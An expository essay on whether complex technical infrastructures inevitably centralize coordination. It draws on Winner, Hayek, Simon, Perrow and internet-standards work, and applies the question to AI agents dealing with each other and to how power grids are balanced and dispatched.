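# Do complex technical infrastructures inevitably centralize coordination, and what follows for AI agents

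## What does it mean to centralize coordination?

Coordination means making the actions of separate parties fit together. Large technical infrastructures depend on it. Power stations have to match their output to what customers use, aircraft have to keep apart, and money that leaves one bank has to arrive at another. Coordination can work by command, as when a dispatcher directs a fleet of taxis, or by shared rules, such as keeping to one side of the road. Prices can also coordinate people, as when a shortage raises the price of a good and attracts more sellers. So can a signal that everyone watches, such as a station clock.

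Some social theorists and business historians have long argued that as a technical system grows larger and more complex, someone at the centre must end up running it. This has become a practical question again with AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools, services or other agents. When agents with different owners interact, something has to coordinate their actions, which could be a central operator or a set of open rules.

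### A strong claim and a weak claim

The claim that complexity centralizes coordination has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, a system that becomes complex enough cannot work without a central coordinator. In the weak version, the system could work without one but is likely to end up with one anyway. A single complex system that runs well without a central coordinator refutes the strong version. Several such systems may not refute the weak version, which has to be tested by comparing many systems and explaining what pushes them toward centralization, such as economies of scale.

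The contrast builds on the work of the political theorist Langdon Winner. Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, distinguished technologies that require a particular form of authority from technologies that are only "strongly compatible with" it. His clearest case of a requirement is the atom bomb, which is so lethal that any government holding one, democratic or not, needs a rigid chain of command around it. His example of compatibility is solar power. Its advocates said that it suited small communities running their own affairs, but they did not say that solar panels need democracy in order to work. (The weak claim goes a little further than compatibility. A technology can sit comfortably with central control without pushing anybody towards it.)

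"Required" here means practically necessary rather than logically necessary, since a ship without a captain is logically possible. Practical necessity is open to argument because it depends on how much delay, expense or danger people will accept, and Winner conceded that the question is "not solely an empirical one". He also worried about how the argument is used in politics, where people often answer appeals to liberty or equality by saying that this is no way to run a railroad.

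Winner also pointed out that within a single communication or transport system, some parts may be open to many arrangements while others allow only one. The arrangement required can also depend on circumstances. A ship at sea may need a captain, but the same ship at the dock needs only a caretaker.

### Engels, Chandler and Hughes on authority in technical systems

In his 1872 essay *On Authority*, Friedrich Engels attacked anarchists who hoped to abolish authority. He defined authority as the imposition of another's will on ours, and asked whether it would disappear if a revolution handed the factories to the workers. In a cotton mill, he observed, the fibre goes through at least six operations, mostly in different rooms, and everyone must keep the same hours because of the steam engine. Railways also need precise hours to prevent collisions, and on a ship in danger, every life depends on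 instant obedience to one person. Engels concluded that such machinery requires this kind of authority under any social order, and that the scope of authority grows as industry grows.

Engels's argument shows only that the mill and the railway need binding decisions, which a large membership can make for itself. He allowed that the mill workers might settle disputed questions by majority vote, and that a committee might direct the railway. He still called this authority, because the outvoted worker has to comply. Only the ship needs a single commander, because danger leaves no time for a vote. The anarchists replied that a delegate merely carries out a commission from the members, and Engels mocked them for thinking that a new name changes the thing. But they had at least noticed that a delegate whom the members can dismiss is in a very different position from an operator whom nobody can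 replace.

A century later, the business historian Alfred Chandler made a related case with far more documentation. By Winner's account, Chandler argued in *The Visible Hand* (1977) that railroads could not run safely and regularly without a large administrative hierarchy. Trains, track, engines and stations were spread over a wide area and needed constant upkeep, which required local managers, and middle and top executives had to coordinate those managers' work. Small family firms, until then the usual form of business, mostly could not manage operations on this scale. Chandler extended the argument to electricity, chemicals and other industries. He granted that culture and politics alter the pattern from one country to the next, though Winner reads the book as leaving little room for real departures from it.

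Winner thought the record shows that many large systems are highly compatible with central management, but not that they require it. Defenders of worker self-management pointed to plants in Yugoslavia and car assembly teams in Sweden, and he did not try to settle whether these examples would generalize. The argument is also limited because Chandler's hierarchy operates within a company. It explains how one railroad coordinated its own trains and staff, but it explains much less about how separate companies with no common boss coordinate with each other.

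Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology, looked beyond the company to the whole system, which included the machines and the firms, banks, laws and engineering schools around them. His *Networks of Power* (1983) compared the early electricity supply of three cities. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), a summary of the book, describes a few large power stations in Chicago and in Berlin, and many small ones across London. The basic technology was the same in all three, and Hughes traced the difference to such things as municipal boundaries and the interests of large customers. He rejected the idea that electric power had an inevitable logic. The comparison counts against the strong claim, at least for the layout of power stations in those decades. It gives the weak claim some support, because Hughes also held that London's scattered supply impeded its industry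 while Chicago's output rose quickly. That support is only suggestive, because the two cities differed in many ways besides their power stations.

Hughes also argued that systems acquire centres partly because their builders want them to. In *The System Must Be First*, a chapter of his later book *American Genesis*, he wrote that American system builders such as Henry Ford and the Chicago utility magnate Samuel Insull shared a "drive to order, centralize, control, and expand". Once the builders had succeeded, their systems acquired what Hughes called technological momentum, because engineers had trained for them, factories had tooled up for them and investors had sunk money in them. Someone who studies a system at that stage can easily mistake its builders' choice to centralize for a technical necessity.

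Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018), in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, call the resulting influence "soft determinism", meaning that a large system constrains what people do without dictating it. They describe such systems as "often centrally" coordinated, which fits the weak claim better than the strong one. They also add later phases to Hughes's account, in which rivals contest control of a mature system, or the system loses momentum and declines, and its managers lose control of it.

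### What counts as a centre

*Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (RFC 9518), by the internet standards engineer Mark Nottingham, defines centralization as a state in which one entity or a small group can exclusively observe, capture, control or extract rent from a function. Extracting rent means charging more than users would pay if they could go elsewhere. When many independent parties share an infrastructure, this definition is more useful than Engels's concept of authority or Chandler's concept of management, neither of which exactly describes what is at issue.

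The most important word in the definition is "exclusively". The definition is also neutral about whether centralization is good or bad. Nottingham would still count an organization with an elected board and strict oversight as a centralizing entity, and he thinks some functions need such an entity.

The term "centralization" is also often used for a single point of failure, a machine or link whose breakdown stops the service. Engineers deal with this by duplicating the part, but duplication doesn't change who controls the service. A company can run its service on a thousand machines in ten countries and still be the only party that decides who may use it. A service can also have a single point of failure without central control. If a small club keeps its email on one old server, a disk failure stops its mail, but no one can prevent the club from moving to another provider the same afternoon.

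The other condition is concentration, where a few firms hold most of a market that others may still enter. Nottingham discusses cloud hosting, in which firms rent out computers over the internet. An outage at a large host can disrupt many websites at once, partly because each host tends to rely on a single codebase and control system. Even so, several firms sell similar services, and customers can switch between them or use two at the same time. He therefore suggests looking at the barriers to doing either. As those barriers rise, concentration gradually becomes centralization.

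The standard picture of these arrangements is older than the internet. Paul Baran (1964), in *On Distributed Communications*, a memorandum for the research organization RAND, asked how several hundred communications stations could go on talking to one another after an enemy attack. He drew three kinds of network:

- In a **centralized** network every station connects to one hub, like the points of a star, and the loss of the hub cuts off everyone.
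- A **decentralized** network joins several small stars into a larger one. It does not always depend on a single point, but the loss of a few hubs can still break it up.
- In a **distributed** network the stations form a mesh, each with links to several neighbours, and a message can take many different routes.

Baran counted a station as surviving only if it escaped destruction and could still reach the largest group of survivors. In his model of 324 stations, very heavy attacks on a mesh with about three times the minimum number of links cut off hardly any of the stations they didn't destroy. Each station would choose the next step of a message's route from its own record of recent traffic, without direction from a control centre.

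Baran's mesh still needed a standard message format, and he proposed a block of perhaps 1,024 bits with space for routing data and error checks. Local routing works only if every station reads the block the same way, so somebody has to set the format. Baran's drawings also show how the stations are connected, but not who owns them. One company could own every station in a perfect mesh and set the terms for all its users. Nottingham finds the same gap between structure and control in blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers keep jointly. The work of running the ledger may be spread very widely while a small group governs its design.

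### Six functions

Splitting coordination into six functions and asking whether each is centralized is usually more useful than asking whether a whole system is. Road traffic has everyday examples of all six.

| Function | What it settles | On the roads | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-setting | How the parties must behave | Driving on the right | A legislature |
| Naming and identity | Who is who | Number plates | One registration agency |
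| Discovery | How to find a party or a place | Maps and signs | Road authorities and many map-makers |
| Live operation | Who does what at this moment | Merging into a lane | The drivers, with traffic lights at busy junctions |
| Settlement | Who pays whom, and when the payment is final | Paying a toll | The operator of each toll road |
| Enforcement | What happens to those who break the rules | A speeding fine | Police and courts |

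Central authorities set traffic rules and register vehicles, but they direct almost none of the traffic as it moves. Millions of people drive to work without a dispatcher. Where paths cross too often for drivers to coordinate by eye, the authorities install a traffic light, so the degree of centralization can vary from place to place even within a single function.

Email is just as mixed. It is a federation, in which independent operators run services that work together as one. Anyone may set up a mail server that follows the protocol, the published rules for exchanging messages, so live operation is open. Addresses, however, usually rely on the domain name system, which has a single agreed source at its top. Enforcement has shifted towards the large providers. Nottingham explains that measures against junk mail have made a private server steadily harder to run, and that a small operator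 has little recourse if a large one refuses its messages.

In chat services, two people's messages can travel directly between them, but the people typically need a third party to find each other. XMPP, an open chat protocol, lets users of different services talk to one another, but operators can switch this off, and many of the largest services that adopted XMPP did.

In *What Can Internet Standards Do About Centralisation?* (2023), Nottingham recalls that he first believed standards could make a difference, but later concluded that documents with no power of their own could not control centralization. He also remarks that when people remove centralization in one place, it has "a habit of popping up elsewhere". Anyone who watches only one function will therefore miss centralization that moves to another.

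### AI agents and why they need to coordinate

Unlike a simple chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an AI agent keeps working toward a goal. It chooses a step, carries it out with a tool such as a web browser, a database or a payment service, reads the result, and chooses again until it finishes or gives up. Some steps involve other agents, which may be acting for someone else.

Suppose a tenant asks an agent to get a broken boiler repaired, and the local heating firms use agents to take bookings. The tenant's agent has to find the firms (discovery) and check that the agent offering a Tuesday visit really acts for a licensed firm (identity). Both agents need a common form for offers and acceptances, so someone must have set one (rules). The Tuesday slot has to stay free while the tenant decides, even if other customers' agents are asking for it (live operation). The deposit has to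 reach the firm (settlement), and if nobody turns up on Tuesday, the tenant will want the firm held to the agreement (enforcement).

If one company owned all these agents, it could manage most of this by giving orders, much as Chandler's railroads did with their own trains. But the owners here are strangers, and the tenant cannot give orders to the firm's agent or inspect its software. The two sides also want different prices. People in this position rely on phone calls, recommendations and the company name on the van. Agents can make such deals quickly and in great numbers, with parties their owners have never heard of, so more of the checking has to rely on arrangements made in advance.

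A single platform could admit the firms, vouch for them, match them with customers, take the payments and expel the cheats. Alternatively, agents could use agent protocols to call tools, exchange tasks with other agents, or pay, while many separate providers handle the remaining functions. In a mixed arrangement, two agents might exchange offers in an entirely open format but depend on one company's registry, a searchable list of agents, to find out whether the heating firm exists.

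## Why might complexity push coordination to a centre, and what pushes back?

If every customer's agent and every heating firm's agent had to work out separately how to deal with each of the others, the number of arrangements would grow much faster than the number of agents. Fifty parties make 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. If all fifty deal through a hub, they need only 50 links. Doubling the membership to 100 doubles the links to the hub but roughly quadruples the pairs, to 4,950. Growth therefore seems to favour a centre, and the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, use this argument for one. (They count each direction separately, so their total for fifty parties would be 2,450.)

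If the fifty parties instead agree on a common protocol, each of them implements it once. That makes 50 implementations, the same as the number of links to a hub, and any two parties can then deal directly. The link count is therefore a reason to have a standard, which somebody has to set, but not necessarily a hub that somebody operates.

A hub operator can enforce good behaviour in a way that a common protocol can't. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that the operator can punish a cheat by cutting off access to the whole network, while a single trading partner can withdraw only its own business. On the other hand, few systems need connections between all 1,225 pairs. If each of the 50 parties deals with only four others, there are 50 × 4 / 2 = 100 pairs, and a hub saves much less.

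### Forces that favour a centre

Economies of scale come from costs that stay much the same however many customers there are. A control room needs staff around the clock whether it serves one town or ten, so a larger operator can charge each customer less. Nottingham cites content delivery networks, which distribute web content for many publishers at a fraction of what each would pay to do it alone. A large operator also collects more data about how people use its service, which it can use to improve the service while keeping the data from rivals. But customers may still be free to leave, so economies of scale lead to concentration more reliably than to centralization.

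Network effects draw new users to the service that already has the most. With an open protocol, a customer of the smallest provider can reach everyone else, so all the protocol's users share the advantage. A single company gains the advantage only if it can separate its users from everyone else's. Nottingham recalls that people once expected the web to decentralize things. Large websites then exploited network effects and secured legal bans on interoperability, which made it harder for users to leave.

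Some functions work only if everyone gets the same answer. If two registries assigned one internet address to two different machines, the network could not reliably route their traffic. Somebody has to keep an authoritative list, or at least divide the addresses into separate blocks for different registries. This is a strong but narrow reason to centralize, because different operators can still run the things that a single list names.

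Tight coupling creates spillovers, which are effects of one party's actions on others. An operator that overloads its equipment to earn a little more may also knock out its neighbours' equipment, without paying for their losses. The fault spreads too fast for the neighbours to negotiate, and a lawsuit comes too late. Someone who can see the whole system and give orders may be able to prevent the damage. Automatic devices that isolate a fault can sometimes do the same without anyone in charge, if their owners have agreed on compatible settings.

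Fraud favours a centre because open admission makes it easy to invent participants. In a Sybil attack, one person creates enough fake members to outvote the real ones. Some blockchains make this harder by requiring participants to use a lot of computing power, whereas a platform can check people before it admits them. Checking has large fixed costs, and an operator with more traffic sees more of the fraud, so policing has its own economies of scale. This is why junk mail has been a much bigger problem for small mail servers than for large ones.

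### Forces that favour local decisions

The best-known argument against central coordination is that the centre can't gather all the knowledge it needs. Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) was a reply to economists who thought that a planning board with enough information could direct a whole economy. Hayek granted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But a lot of useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which ship is about to sail half empty or which machine is standing idle. This knowledge changes constantly, and statisticians who summarize it for a central office have to lump together things that differ in important ways. Hayek concluded that planners must leave decisions that depend on it to the "man on the spot".

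That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices supply it. Suppose a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a new use for the metal. Either way the price rises, and tin users economize without knowing which happened. Some of them switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn, so the adjustment spreads through the economy with nobody directing it. Hayek compared producers watching prices to an engineer watching a few dials.

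No one directs the tin market, but it relies on common institutions. Traders have to agree on what counts as a ton of tin, and courts have to enforce their contracts. Prices also take time to work, and they may give no warning of a fault that will spread within seconds. Hayek's argument is therefore strongest for decisions that depend on local facts and can wait for the market. It applies much less to naming, where the purpose is for everyone to use the same list.

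The social scientist Herbert Simon gave a different reason to doubt that complexity requires close central control in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He used "complex system" to mean one with many parts whose interactions make the whole hard to predict. He argued that many such systems are "nearly decomposable", meaning that their parts fall into groups with strong interactions inside each group and weak ones between groups.

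His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room even out in hours, while the whole building takes days. In the short run each room behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only in aggregate. Once the cubicles in each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to track the building's temperatures.

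Simon explained why such systems are common with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable units of ten parts and then combines these ten at a time, so he loses very little work when he is interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Simon called the resulting structure a hierarchy, but he used the word for any nesting of parts within parts, even when no part is in charge of another.

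A building with more rooms is more complex, but it hardly needs more coordination between rooms, which counts against any simple link between complexity and centralization. Other complex systems may not divide so easily. Simon described near decomposability, where the parts of a system interact only weakly with each other, as a rather strong property, and he noted that nerve cells and telephone wires permit strong interactions over great distances. Infrastructures often exist to connect distant places, so engineers have to check whether a particular one is nearly decomposable.

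The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues called an arrangement polycentric if it has many decision-making centres that are formally independent of one another. These centres may compete, contract with each other, or take disputes to a central body. In the 1970s, American reformers wanted to merge small police departments into large ones because they expected economies of scale. Ostrom's group compared departments that served similar neighbourhoods in cities such as Indianapolis, Chicago and St. Louis, and found no case in which a large centralized department outperformed the smaller ones across a range of measures.

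In a wider study of 80 metropolitan areas, the group found that departments rarely duplicated each other's work. Areas were more efficient when many departments provided direct services such as patrols, and when only a few producers supplied radio communications and crime laboratories. Economies of scale evidently differed between tasks. But police departments are loosely coupled. A badly run department doesn't make its neighbour fail within seconds, so these results may not apply to systems where failures can spread that fast.

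### Perrow's dilemma and the high-reliability reply

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some systems need central and local control at the same time. He developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which four failures combined. Perrow recounts in *Accidents, Normal* that the operators could easily have dealt with any one of the failures separately. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings, the operators made things worse by following their training, and over half of the reactor core melted.

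Perrow classified systems by their interactions and their coupling. Interactions are linear if people can foresee where a failure will lead, as on an assembly line, and complex if failures can combine in unexpected ways. Coupling is tight if processes run fast, in a fixed order and with little slack. A dam has linear interactions and tight coupling. A university has complex interactions, but its coupling is loose because a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can retract a bad decision.

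Perrow argued that tight coupling requires central decisions, because events move quickly and only people at the top can see the state of the whole system. He thought complex interactions require local decisions, because only operators close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. A nuclear plant has both properties, so its operators would have to follow central orders immediately and also use their own judgment. Perrow thought it "difficult, and perhaps impossible" to run a system both ways. He found that risky systems were usually too centralized, partly because designers and managers prefer centralization, and he saw no clear solution except a massive redesign that would sacrifice some efficiency.

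Other researchers replied that some "high-reliability organizations" do combine the two. They studied aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams. A carrier has a strict chain of command, yet even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. They attributed much of this to training, which teaches everyone the same responses to a crisis, so people acting on their own still act compatibly.

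In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), the safety engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson objected that these organizations are loosely coupled and so don't refute Perrow. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time for correcting a mistake, and a carrier's crew in peacetime can delay or divert planes. The sailor's authority is also very limited, since he can stop a landing but not order one. In a tightly coupled system, uncoordinated local decisions can themselves cause an accident. Dulac and colleagues cite the ferry disaster at Zeebrugge in Belgium, where the people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the schedule didn't know how their decisions affected one another.

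They also thought Perrow was too pessimistic. They argued that he focused on redundancy, such as backup equipment, which itself adds complexity, and neglected the option of simplifying a system or loosening its coupling. Perrow himself noted that separation rules and narrow routes had loosened the coupling of air traffic. This point matters more for the claim about complexity than who was right about aircraft carriers, because if designers can choose how tightly to couple a system, the need for central control is partly a result of their choices.

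### Could AI strengthen the case for central decisions?

Hayek's argument depends on how much a central office can learn and process, and AI may increase both. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig examine this in a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume on transformative AI, by which they mean AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. They model a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a cafe. All three put in effort that no contract can fully specify, and they later bargain over the proceeds. Whoever owns an asset, such as a cafe's ovens, has something to fall back on if the bargaining fails, and so has more reason to make an effort.

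The result depends mainly on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, is the factor by which effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both cafes' assets together. Local autonomy, α, is the share of a manager's productivity that would survive without headquarters, and ranges from 0 to 1. Central ownership is sure to produce more in total if

λ > 1 + 3α.

When α is 0.2, for example, coordination has to make effort more than 1.6 times as productive. (Central ownership may still win below this threshold, for instance if headquarters' own effort is especially valuable.)

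Local ownership is better, however, if each manager has knowledge that nobody else can acquire, as Hayek would have expected. Headquarters can own the ovens but can't use them without the manager, so central ownership doesn't improve coordination and gives the manager less reason to make an effort. But if AI can extract the manager's knowledge from sales records and transcripts, headquarters can own both the knowledge and the ovens, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

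Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then consider N identical managers and a headquarters that can process only K of their assets. Central ownership is now sure to be better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With fifty cafes and an α of 0.2, λ has to exceed about 6 if headquarters can process ten of them, but only about 1.2 if it can process all fifty. An AI system that increases K could therefore shift many decisions to headquarters.

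Their early evidence comes mainly from retail. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart's central managers decided which items each store would stock and how many. The four largest American retailers increased their share of the market from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. But Mrs. Fields and Walmart, like Chandler's railroads, were directing their own operations. The market share figures measure concentration, which has many possible causes.

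The model assumes that the managers can't team up without headquarters. For infrastructure, this is its most important assumption, because an open protocol makes such teamwork possible. If the two managers can instead coordinate directly and gain the same multiplier, the condition for central ownership under the chapter's bargaining rule becomes λ > (1 + 2α)/(1 − α). At an α of 0.2, the threshold rises only from 1.6 to 1.75, but at 0.5 it rises from 2.5 to 4. The case for headquarters is therefore much weaker if the managers are fairly capable on their own.

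Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also assume that every combination of assets gains by the same factor, which they concede is a strong assumption. In a nearly decomposable system, most pairs of assets would gain very little from joint direction. AI can also bring headquarters' knowledge to the managers, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this could make decentralization feasible where it wasn't before. They still expect the centre to have the advantage when the parts depend heavily on one another.

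Even if AI can record what people know, they may not share it. A chain can require its shops to share sales data, but the heating firms in the boiler example would have good reason to hide the lowest price they would accept, especially from a platform that bargains with them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention other obstacles, including privacy law and decisions that can't wait for a signal to reach a distant centre. Their model gives a fairly good reason to expect more central direction within large firms, but a weaker reason to expect it between independent firms.

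### Predictions for the cases

The table states what each force predicts for the functions it acts on, and what would count against the prediction.

| Force | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Growing number of parties | With a common protocol, a system can grow without a central operator for live operation | Systems with a common protocol need a central operator once they grow large, even if no other force is present |
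| Need for one unique answer | Naming has a single agreed source, even if other functions are open | Conflicting lists of names are in wide use without causing trouble |
| Economies of scale and network effects | Concentration becomes centralization only where switching is hard | One party gains exclusive control although users can easily leave |
| Tight coupling | Live operation is more central where faults spread faster, and less central after designers add slack | A tightly coupled system runs safely for years on local decisions alone |
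| Tight coupling with complex interactions | Central controllers miss faults that local staff could have caught, or local actions clash | A system with both properties combines central and local control and has very few serious accidents |
| Cost of policing fraud | Enforcement shifts to large parties as fraud grows, even if live operation stays open | Small operators keep fraud out as cheaply and effectively as large ones |
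| Dispersed knowledge | Decisions that depend on changing local facts stay local until a centre can obtain and process those facts | Central planners do well without the facts, or decisions stay local when a centre has the facts, the capacity and much to gain |

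## How do power grids coordinate?

A grid's wires store almost no electricity, so power stations have to produce what customers are using at every moment. If customers suddenly use more, the extra energy comes first from the spinning generators, which slow down slightly. The generators' speed sets the frequency of the current, normally 60 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. Frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when there is a surplus. If it moves too far from its normal value, protective equipment disconnects generators to prevent damage, which can turn a small shortage into a blackout.

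An interconnection is a set of grids whose generators turn in step. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, which writes reliability standards for North American grids, compares each interconnection to a single large machine. Its faults affect everyone connected to it, but utilities chose to connect their grids because doing so saved them money.

### What utilities gained by pooling

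Power stations are expensive to build, and their owners pay for them whether they run or not. *The Development Of The Central Station*, an early lecture on the business, called interest "the largest factor in cost". A company pays the same interest to serve a customer who uses power a few hours a year as to serve one who uses it ten hours a day. Samuel Insull therefore looked for customers who wanted power at different times. Streetcars, factories and homes could share the same generators if their busiest hours didn't coincide.

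Load diversity is the variation in when customers' demand peaks. Suppose two districts each need 100 MW at their peak, and each draws 40 MW while the other is peaking. Two separate utilities would need 200 MW of plant. If the districts are connected, they never draw more than 140 MW in total, so they need 30% less plant. If each district builds 70 MW, the line between them has to carry only 30 MW. The saving disappears if both districts peak at the same hour.

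Pooling also saves on reserves. A utility on its own needs enough standby capacity to replace its largest running generator, while connected utilities can share that reserve. *Load Diversity* (Mcdaniel and Gabrielle, 1965) describes both kinds of saving.

Insull's companies achieved these savings by serving many kinds of customers themselves, but separate companies can achieve them by agreement. After a 1925 study predicted large savings, three utilities in Pennsylvania and New Jersey formed a power pool in 1927, which grew into today's PJM. Load diversity is therefore a good reason to connect grids and plan their output together, but it doesn't require a single owner.

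### Control from seconds to hours

When a large generator fails, several layers of control respond in turn. They overlap somewhat, and the times below are approximate.

| Time after the failure | What happens | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| First seconds | Spinning machines give up stored energy and slow down | Nobody; this is physics |
| Seconds to a minute | Other generators raise their output | An automatic device on each generator |
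| 1 to 10 minutes | The area that lost the generator replaces its power | That area's control centre |
| 10 minutes to hours | Operators restore reserves and rearrange production | Area or regional control centres, often through a market |

The device on each generator is a governor, which works much like a car's cruise control. It measures the frequency and adjusts the generator's output by a preset rule called droop. With 5% droop, a frequency error of 5%, or 3 Hz on a 60 Hz system, calls for the generator's full capacity. A fall of 0.06 Hz is a fiftieth of that, so it raises output by 2% of capacity. A 500 MW generator adds 10 MW and a 100 MW generator adds 2 MW, without any message passing between them. (Real governors ignore very small errors, so they respond slightly less, and a generator already running flat out can't add anything.)

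Grid frequency works like the price of tin in Hayek's example. Every generator responds to a power shortage without information about where it began. But the signal works only because someone has set compatible rules for responding to it.

The fastest decisions in a power grid are local, even though the grid is tightly coupled and Perrow thought tight coupling required central decisions. A control centre would usually be too slow, since its systems typically collect data every two to six seconds. Engineers decide in advance how each machine will respond, so the need for speed centralizes rule-setting more than live operation. This method has a long record. NERC notes that interconnections lose generators daily, and droop, one of these preset responses, routinely stops the resulting fall in frequency.

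Droop can't bring the frequency all the way back to 60 Hz, however, because governors supply extra power only while the frequency is low. That job falls to balancing authorities, which keep supply and demand in balance within their own areas. Each one calculates its area control error (ACE). Leaving out small corrections for faulty meters and, in the West, for clock drift, the formula is

ACE = (NA − NS) − 10B(FA − FS).

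NA is the actual net flow of power out of the area and NS is the scheduled flow, with imports counted as negative. FA and FS are the actual and scheduled frequencies. B is the area's bias, a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 Hz that sets how much the area must help correct the frequency when it is off target. The factor of 10 converts B to megawatts per hertz.

In NERC's example, an area with a bias of −50 is buying 300 MW but taking 310 MW, and the frequency is 60.01 Hz. Its ACE is (−310 + 300) − 10(−50)(0.01) = −10 + 5 = −5 MW. The area should generate 5 MW more, even though the frequency is slightly high, because it is taking more power from its neighbours than it is buying.

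The formula also lets each area tell whether it is responsible for correcting an imbalance. Suppose the frequency falls to 59.98 Hz because a power station has failed in another area. A healthy area with the same bias and no scheduled trades sends out an extra 10 MW through its governors. Its ACE is 10 − 10(−50)(−0.02) = 0, so its control centre leaves the extra output in place. The area that lost the station has a large negative ACE and must replace the missing power. Each control centre can work this out from the frequency and the meters on its own borders.

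Size alone doesn't force a grid into one control room. No single control room runs the Eastern or the Western Interconnection. In 2016, the U.S. Energy Information Administration counted 36 balancing authorities in the East and 37 in the West, including some in Canada and Mexico. Texas, a much smaller interconnection, has just one. Balancing authorities match supply with demand in their own areas, while reliability coordinators watch over wider regions and step in when a problem crosses an area's borders. The East is also steadier than Texas, since losing 1,000 MW of generation lowers its frequency by about 0.05 Hz, compared with about 0.15 Hz in Texas.

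### Why dispatch is more central

Dispatch means deciding which power stations run and how much each produces. Buyers and sellers can't easily settle this between themselves, as they do for most goods, because electricity doesn't follow the route named in a contract. Suppose three identical lines join towns A, B and C in a triangle, and a generator in A sells 90 MW to B. About 60 MW flows directly and 30 MW flows through C, because the longer path has twice the resistance to the flow. If the line from A to C can carry only 20 MW, the sale can't exceed 60 MW, even if the direct line could carry more.

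Every electricity trade can use up line capacity that other traders need. *Decentralization/centralization in controlling the Internet and the power grid* (Paganini, 2023) concludes that simple pairwise markets won't work and that economic dispatch needs central optimization. In large American markets, the operator collects offers from generators, and a central computer calculates the cheapest combination that the lines can carry and a price for each location. The owners still supply the knowledge of their own costs, as Hayek would have wanted.

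Paganini's conclusion is too strong if it means that one operator must dispatch a whole interconnection. Utilities in much of the western United States have long dispatched their own power stations and arranged trades in advance, with coordinators checking that the lines could carry them. This meant giving up some savings, and many utilities have since joined the Western Energy Imbalance Market, which the California grid operator runs in real time. They remain responsible for balancing their own areas. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells power in the Northwest, reported in *How two FERC orders revolutionized the power utility industry* (2024) that day-ahead markets were also taking shape. The West is centralizing more of its dispatch without merging its balancing authorities.

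### How blackouts and competition changed the centre

On 9 November 1965, a protective relay with too low a setting disconnected a line from a hydroelectric station in Ontario. The remaining lines overloaded and disconnected in turn, and about 30 million people in Ontario and the north-eastern United States lost power. The industry responded in 1968 by founding NERC, originally a voluntary council, to agree on common reliability rules, while utilities kept control of their own grids.

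A different pressure came from competition. Utilities owned both power stations and transmission lines, so they could keep rival generators out by refusing to carry their power. The lines were a chokepoint because rivals couldn't easily get transmission elsewhere. In 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) responded with Order No. 888, *Promoting Wholesale Competition Through Open Access Non-discriminatory Transmission Services by Public Utilities*, which required the owners to publish minimum terms of service and offer them without discrimination. A companion rule, Order No. 889, made them post information about transmission services on a shared online system, so rivals could see what was available.

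According to Power Magazine's *Third time the charm for unbiased open access?*, three years after requiring open access, FERC found that utilities were still obstructing their competitors. FERC's Order 2000 encouraged utilities to hand operation of their lines to regional organizations.

PJM shows what this change involved. By PJM's account, a department of one member utility ran the pool for most of its history. In 1997 PJM became fully independent, elected its own board, admitted members that weren't utilities and opened a bid-based market. It operates transmission lines but doesn't own them. It later absorbed utilities as far west as Chicago and now serves roughly 20% of American electricity demand, according to *Making Connections* (LaRiccia, Gramlich and Kaplan, 2026).

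Regulators opened electricity generation to competition partly by further centralizing the operation of the wires. The physics was much the same in 1927, when a utility's department did this job, and utilities in much of the Southeast still run their own grids. PJM's expansion is therefore better evidence for the weak claim than for the strong one. It also shows that a central operator can lower barriers to entry if it owns no power stations it could favour.

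On 14 August 2003, overgrown trees brought down power lines in Ohio while the alarm software of the local utility, FirstEnergy, wasn't working. The utility's staff didn't realize how serious the problem was, and the regional coordinator lacked the current data it needed to warn them. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. An official inquiry found that several parties had broken NERC's voluntary rules. Congress provided for mandatory standards in 2005, and FERC approved the first large set in 2007. One later standard, discussed in FERC's *Frequency Response and Frequency Bias Setting Reliability Standard*, requires each balancing authority to provide a share of the frequency response that its interconnection needs. Rule-setting became more centralized after both this blackout and the earlier one, and enforcement did too after 2003, but neither blackout led to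 a single control room for the East.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, cutting off more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators, which published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary of the panel's work, attributes the collapse to many interacting factors. The blackout was the first of its kind in Europe to result from excessive voltage.

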